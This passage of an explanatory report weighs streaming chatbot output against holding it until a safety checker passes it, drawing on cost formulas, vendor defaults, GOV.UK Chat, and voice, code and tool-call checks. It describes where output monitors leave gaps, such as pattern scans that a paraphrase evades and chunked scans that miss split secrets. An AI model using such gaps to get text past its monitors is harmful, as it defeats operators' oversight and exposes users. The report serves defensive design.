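If the operator buffers text on the server until it passes, the violations the checker catches do no harm. Only the missed ones remain:

harm with buffering = q × (1 − s) × H(all)

Buffering therefore prevents the difference between the two, which leads to a simple rule:

buffer if q × s × H(e) > cost of the added delay

Suppose one answer in 10,000 breaks the policy and the checker catches 80 percent of them. The operator values the harm of a 212-token exposure, the figure from the worked example, at $50, and would pay 0.1 cents to spare a user one second of waiting. All these values except the 212 tokens are invented. Buffering then prevents harm worth

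0.0001 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.004, or 0.4 cents per answer

Releasing the output in 200-token chunks delays the first words by 2.65 seconds. That delay costs about 0.27 cents, which is low enough to make chunking worthwhile. Holding back the whole output delays the first words by 10.15 seconds and costs about one cent, which is more than the value of the harm it prevents.

The next table shows how much harm an exposure must do before each method is better than streaming first, assuming that the checker flags a violation in the chunk where the violation starts.

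| Share of answers that break the policy | Chunked release is worthwhile above | A full hold is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3 | $13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $33 | $127 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3,300 | $12,700 |

An operator who already uses chunked release should compare a full hold with chunked release rather than with immediate streaming. The full hold adds 7.5 seconds of delay, which costs 0.75 cents, and the only extra protection is against text that chunked release still lets through, such as the harmless-looking opening of a dangerous procedure.

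The operator doesn't need to know *q* and *s* separately, because their product is the share of answers the checker flags correctly. If it flags 40 of 100,000 answers and human reviewers confirm eight, *q* × *s* is 0.00008, as in the example. The harm is much harder to estimate. The downside of waiting is also uncertain, and it may not rise steadily with each second, since participants in Tan and colleagues' study rated answers higher after nine seconds than after two.

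### What buffering can't prevent

Violations that the checker misses reach the user whether or not the operator buffers. If a complete violating answer does $200 of harm, the missed ones in the example cost

0.0001 × 0.2 × $200 = $0.004

per answer, which is as much as buffering prevents. Raising the checker's recall from 80 to 90 percent would halve this, and if the better checker is equally fast, nobody has to wait longer.

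A better checker also strengthens the case for buffering, because a buffer is useful only when the checker flags something. If it flags nothing, holding back the whole response only adds delay.

The formula uses the same recall either way, but a checker that reads the whole answer may catch more. If a full hold raised recall from 80 to 85 percent, it would prevent another 0.1 cents of harm per answer. The total harm prevented would then be 0.5 cents, still about half the cost of the delay.

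The harm also depends on what kind of text gets out. An insult or a phone number takes only about a dozen tokens, so using smaller chunks to reduce the exposure from 212 tokens to 62 hardly helps. Instructions do little harm until they contain enough steps to follow. If a dangerous procedure takes 800 tokens and has ten equal steps, a reader who would have seen two full steps in 212 tokens sees less than one in 62. Smaller chunks therefore remove much of the harm from instructions, and a stream-first system can use them without delaying the text.

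An operator can hold text back for some checks and not for others. For example, a quick pattern search can look for phone numbers before each piece of text goes out, while a slower check for dangerous instructions runs alongside the stream.

### What developers do

No representative data exist on how many chatbots hold text back until it passes a check. *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, claims that most teams build streaming first and add checks later, but gives no figures.

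*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest survey, though it covers agents rather than chatbots. It collected responses about 86 systems in real or pilot use. Of the 53 systems with data on acceptable response time, 66 percent were allowed to take minutes or longer. Many developers therefore have time for a full check, but the figures don't show whether they use it. The respondents came largely from AI events, an online course and professional networks, so they may not represent developers in general.

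Vendors' defaults are easier to establish, and most vendors check text before showing it. Azure and Bedrock do this by default even when the developer asks for a stream. OpenAI's Guardrails library and NVIDIA's toolkit do it only until the developer turns on streaming. A developer who turns on streaming to make an app feel faster may not notice that users can now see text before it has been checked.

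Cisco's DefenseClaw, which checks traffic between apps and models, combines two approaches. In the mode that blocks violations, it holds back the first 1,024 bytes of an answer (about 250 tokens), then scans again after every 500 characters. At the worked example's speed, the first words would appear after nearly four seconds. These scans search only for fixed patterns, so a paraphrase can get through. They don't use the product's language-model judge, because running it on each piece would presumably take too long. Holding back the opening makes some sense, since violations often begin there, but users get less protection from violations that begin later.

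Drupal's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* concerns an AI add-on for the website-building system Drupal. The add-on's checks worked only on complete answers, so a user watching the stream received all the text before it was checked.

### How speed complaints lead to weaker checks

Developers often discover the safety setting while trying to fix slow streaming. In the OpenAI forum thread *In GPT4 streamed responses all chunks come in a single batch*, a developer asked why streamed text had begun to arrive all at once. Another saw the same on Azure and suspected congestion. A third explained that Azure's content filter caused the batches and that running it asynchronously would stop them. AI SDK's troubleshooting page gives the same advice for slow streaming on Azure. Neither the reply nor the page mentions that users would then see unchecked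 text.

The developers of LibreChat, an open-source chat app, discussed the risk. In *feat* (2026), a proposed change to the app's code, a programmer called dlew added a setting for choosing between Bedrock's synchronous and asynchronous modes. The maintainer, danny-avila, asked whether asynchronous could be the default because it seemed "better for most use cases". dlew replied that asynchronous mode was "inherently less safe" and that people should have to opt into it. danny-avila answered "fair enough" and accepted the change in May 2026. LibreChat's documentation now lists synchronous mode as the default.

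Dlew had tested the asynchronous mode and confirmed that it was faster, so the disagreement with danny-avila was only about which mode should be the default. Danny-avila may well be right that most LibreChat installations do better with faster text, but the default also applies to a clinic or bank whose staff never looked at the setting. A hobbyist who gets the safer default loses a few seconds and can change the setting, while a clinic that gets the faster one may discover the problem only after a patient's details have appeared on screen.

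Commenters described various home-made solutions in a Hacker News thread started by curious-tech-12, *How do you add guard rails in LLM response without breaking streaming?* One commenter recommended streaming at once and cancelling if a check fails, because "Perfect is the enemy of good enough". Someone who runs model serving at the data company Databricks wrote that developers usually check the text in batches of tokens. Another suggestion was to generate the whole answer, or a large piece of it, before releasing it at a natural pace.

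One developer in the thread tried having the model draft, check and rewrite its answer, but text could take 30 seconds or more to appear. That developer now has the model list the rules and plan its answer in a hidden passage before replying. This may improve the answers, but nothing independent checks what the user sees. The thread contains only a handful of volunteers' accounts, so it can't show which approach is most common.

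### A government chatbot that holds back every answer

GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, is an unusually well-documented example of holding back the whole answer until it is checked. It uses official guidance to answer questions about matters such as tax, benefits and visas. One model call produces an answer and another checks it. The user receives only results that have passed, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, from the Government Digital Service (GDS), which built the chatbot, lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric among the things the check looks for.

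GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, almost exactly as long as the full hold in the worked example. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), users found this acceptable, and 64 percent of those surveyed in the app were satisfied with the chatbot. The team also asked 144 people to try answers at four speeds and in three response modes. People were more satisfied with faster answers, and streaming tested well. The hold causes only part of the wait, because the team also chose accurate models over fast ones.

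The team is considering streaming, but it would first have to redesign some of its checks, which it expects to be substantial work. The decision rule doesn't account for this work. A team that builds its checks for complete answers may keep holding back each answer until it is complete and checked, only because switching would take months, even if releasing answers in chunks would be better for users.

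GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024) describes an earlier choice about how to check held answers. The team could use one model call to check for every problem or a separate call for each. Separate calls would have been more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive, so the team chose the single call. It was also worried that false alarms would stop people from getting useful answers, and it was prepared to accept some missed violations in a closed pilot. That tolerance makes less sense for a public service, and GOV.UK Chat has been open to all users of the government's app since May 2026.

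### Should unchecked text ever appear?

One argument for checking every word first is that sent text can't be taken back. Examples on tianpan.co include a leaked phone number, a defamatory sentence that someone screenshots, and a wrong medical claim that someone acts on. Supporters of streaming can reply that people read slowly. In the worked example, a steady reader has covered only about 14 of the 212 exposed tokens when the stream stops. But slow reading doesn't help with the leaked phone number, because the harm falls on someone other than the reader and a copy of the text may survive.

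The person whose number leaks also gains nothing from a faster chatbot. If developers weigh total harm against total waiting time, many users' convenience can outweigh one stranger's privacy, and some people will reject that on principle. But buffering doesn't avoid the trade-off, because a checker that misses one leak in five still exposes some strangers. An operator who found any such leak unacceptable would have to keep all private data away from the model.

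Uncertainty about the harm is a better reason for caution. Suppose an operator thinks that an exposure usually does $10 of harm but has a 5 percent chance of doing $10,000. The average is then

0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $509.50

which is four times the $127 above which a full hold is worthwhile in the example. A small chance of a disaster can therefore decide the matter. Against this, the worst cases will also occur among the missed violations, where the user receives the complete answer. If most of the risk comes from one subject, such as weapons, the operator could refuse to discuss it or pause only the suspicious answers, and leave everyone else's unaffected.

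Supporters of fast display can make a strong argument from the example's figures. The checker catches one violation in 12,500 answers, so for every exposure it prevents, a full hold causes about 35 hours of waiting across all users, and chunked release causes about nine. Opponents reply that each person waits only ten seconds for an answer that takes two and a half minutes to read, which may do no noticeable harm. How to add up thousands of small inconveniences is partly a value judgement, but GDS's users did prefer faster answers, so the total isn't zero.

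The "good enough" argument is weaker. Stopping a stream prevents some harm compared with having no checker, but that doesn't justify showing text before the checker has read it. If the whole 800-token answer is a violation, the stream-first system in the example releases 212 tokens and blocks the other 588. Chunked release would withhold all 800 if the checker flagged the first chunk, and the user would wait only 2.65 seconds longer for the first words.

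A slow product may also drive people to a less safe one. An employee who gets tired of waiting for the company's chatbot may paste the same question into a public one, where none of the company's rules apply. This could outweigh the benefit of a strict check, but there seems to be little direct evidence of how often it happens. On compar:IA, the French comparison site, waiting had little effect on follow-up questions until delays became very long.

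Much of the disagreement is about the two extremes of holding back the whole answer until it is checked and streaming it at once. At the speed of a typical current model, checking a short first chunk before showing it avoids most of the delay and most of the exposure. The remaining disagreement is about answers whose danger becomes clear only late, and products for which even a one-second delay is too long.

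### Voice

A voice assistant can't withdraw words the listener has heard, which is a reason to check them first. But checking can leave a silence on the call, which is awkward and may make the caller think the line has dropped.

ElevenLabs' *Guardrails*, the documentation for its voice and text agents, describes a choice between two modes. In "blocking" mode, the agent waits for the check before it replies, which typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. In "streaming" mode, the check adds no delay, but a little audio can play before the system ends the call, often less than half a second (about one word at 150 words a minute).

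The company recommends streaming for voice and blocking for text, probably because speech delivers words more slowly. During a 350-millisecond check, a voice agent says less than one word, while the model in the worked example writes about 21. A short text reply may even arrive in full before the check finishes. But the company's custom rules use streaming by default, so the developer of a text agent has to change the setting to follow this advice.

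OpenAI also takes advantage of text being generated faster than it is spoken. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, its toolkit checks the transcript of a spoken reply every 100 characters and once more at the end. If the transcript arrives at 80 tokens a second and a check takes 0.15 seconds, the first result comes about half a second into the speech. By then the check has covered about 19 words, and the listener has heard one. Even if the developer checks only the complete transcript, a 600-word reply is ready after ten seconds, when the listener has heard about 25 words.

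This is much less exposure than text on a screen produces, but it doesn't protect against a name or a diagnosis at the start of a reply. The operator can fill the time during the first check with a fixed phrase such as "Let me look into that". OpenAI suggests such phrases for when an agent is using a tool, and they would work equally well here because a sentence the operator wrote in advance needs no checking.

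False alarms are a bigger problem for voice agents that stream. In that mode, ElevenLabs can only respond to a flagged reply by ending the call. If the checker wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies and a call contains 20, about 18 percent of calls would end by mistake, assuming independent errors. In blocking mode, the agent can instead discard the reply and try again, up to three times. The caller may never know anything went wrong, but if a reply takes one second to generate and 0.35 seconds to check, three retries add about four seconds of silence. ElevenLabs warns that blocking can behave less predictably in voice calls, especially with retries.

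For calls where a wrong sentence could do serious harm, developers can split the work into stages. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a chain in which one program turns the caller's speech into text, an agent writes the answer, and another program reads it aloud. The app can wait for an approved answer before generating any speech. OpenAI recommends this design for customer support and for conversations that need many approvals. Waiting for approval amounts to a full hold, but spoken answers are usually short. At the worked example's speed, a 40-word answer would be ready to be read aloud after about 1.3 seconds, not counting the time the other two programs need.

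### Code

Program code can be hard to check while the model is writing it. Many security scanners can read only complete, valid code, so they reject a fragment that ends in the middle of a line. *SecReason* (2026), which presents a system that looks for security flaws in code a model drafts while reasoning, explains that if a scanner waits for the whole block, the model may write more code that depends on a flaw before the scanner finds it.

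The system therefore checks at the end of each statement, the code equivalent of a sentence. But a problem can span two statements. For example, one might store what a visitor typed into a web form and another might put that text into a database query, which could let the visitor send commands to the database. A scanner has to examine both statements to find the problem, but rescanning everything after each statement can stall the stream.

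AWS advises waiting until the code is finished to check it, and compares this to a pre-commit hook, a script that runs when a programmer is about to record a change in a project's history. It also recommends checking the user's request when it arrives. Under the decision rule, delaying the display has little benefit because a security flaw does almost no harm until somebody runs the program.

Checking less often also saves money, because AWS charges for each type of safeguard at every check. With three safeguards, a 5,000-character function uses 300 billing units if it is checked every 50 characters, but only 15 if it is checked every 1,000.

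AWS's sample program for the final check splits the finished file into non-overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters, so it may miss an access key that falls across two pieces. A final check also doesn't protect a programmer who copies code from the screen and runs it before the check.

### Tool calls

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a structured request asking other software to do something, such as refund a payment or delete a file. A half-written call does nothing, and all the harm occurs when the software executes the finished call, so tool calls are well suited to being held in full until they are checked. A 0.15-second automatic check on each call adds 15 seconds to a job of 100 calls, but it lets the operator stop an action that might be impossible to undo.

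OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check every proposed tool call against what the user has authorised. The software should reject unauthorised calls, pause unclear or risky ones for a person to approve, and refuse to proceed if nobody is available to review them. OpenAI's voice toolkit similarly lets developers mark a tool as needing approval, so that the app asks the user before running it.

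Human approval is much slower than an automatic check. If a person needs five seconds for each decision, 100 calls take more than eight minutes, and the person may stop reading carefully long before the end. For tools that the developer's own code runs, the toolkit lets the user approve repeated calls for the rest of a session. This saves time, but nobody reviews the later calls individually.

Checking an agent's reply doesn't replace checking its actions. ElevenLabs suggests a rule against issuing refunds unless a tool has confirmed that the customer is eligible. If the rule applies only to the agent's reply, it may block the announcement of a refund that has already gone through. OpenAI's example sends the refund request to a server, where a separate agent can evaluate it before the result returns to the conversation.

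### Background work

When nobody is watching an answer appear, only the time until it is complete matters, and a full hold adds only the time the check takes. With the invented values used earlier, a delay of 0.15 seconds costs 0.015 cents, so a full hold is worthwhile if an exposure does more than about $1.88 of harm, compared with $127 when a user is waiting for the first words.

Agents often seem to do work that no user is waiting for. Of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 15 could run without a user waiting, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. One prepares the paperwork that clinicians need for insurance approval, and another helps software engineers sort through incidents. The interviewed teams reported that agents taking minutes were still ten times as fast as people doing the same work. When no user is waiting, an operator can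 use a slower, more careful checker or have an employee read the result before it goes out.

Only five of the 20 systems had to respond in real time. Two of the five were voice agents, and delay was the main difficulty in deploying them.

### Children, regulated advice and legal duties

The risk of showing a wrong medicine dose favours holding back the whole answer until it is checked. A dose is only a few tokens long, and a patient may act on it. Whether it is safe can also depend on the rest of the answer, because a dose that is right for adults may be dangerous without the next sentence, which warns against giving it to children. Microsoft similarly recommends Azure's buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, but that mode releases text in chunks and may therefore show the dose before the filter has checked the warning.

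ElevenLabs gives examples of rules for such services: a healthcare receptionist shouldn't give medical advice, a banking agent shouldn't recommend investments, and an education agent should refuse to give step-by-step instructions for dangerous experiments. The company's default streaming mode is a questionable choice for these rules, particularly in text.

The case for a full hold is similar in a service for children. An adult may shrug off a crude or frightening sentence that would upset a child. Answers for children can also be short, so holding them back adds little delay. In the worked example, a 100-token answer appears after 1.9 seconds, 1.4 seconds later than the first word of an unchecked stream.

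No law seems to specifically require operators to check a chatbot's text before displaying it. The clearest obligation is contractual and comes from the conditions Microsoft attaches to its copyright cover. These conditions apply only to services whose safety settings the customer can change, not to Copilot products with fixed safety systems.
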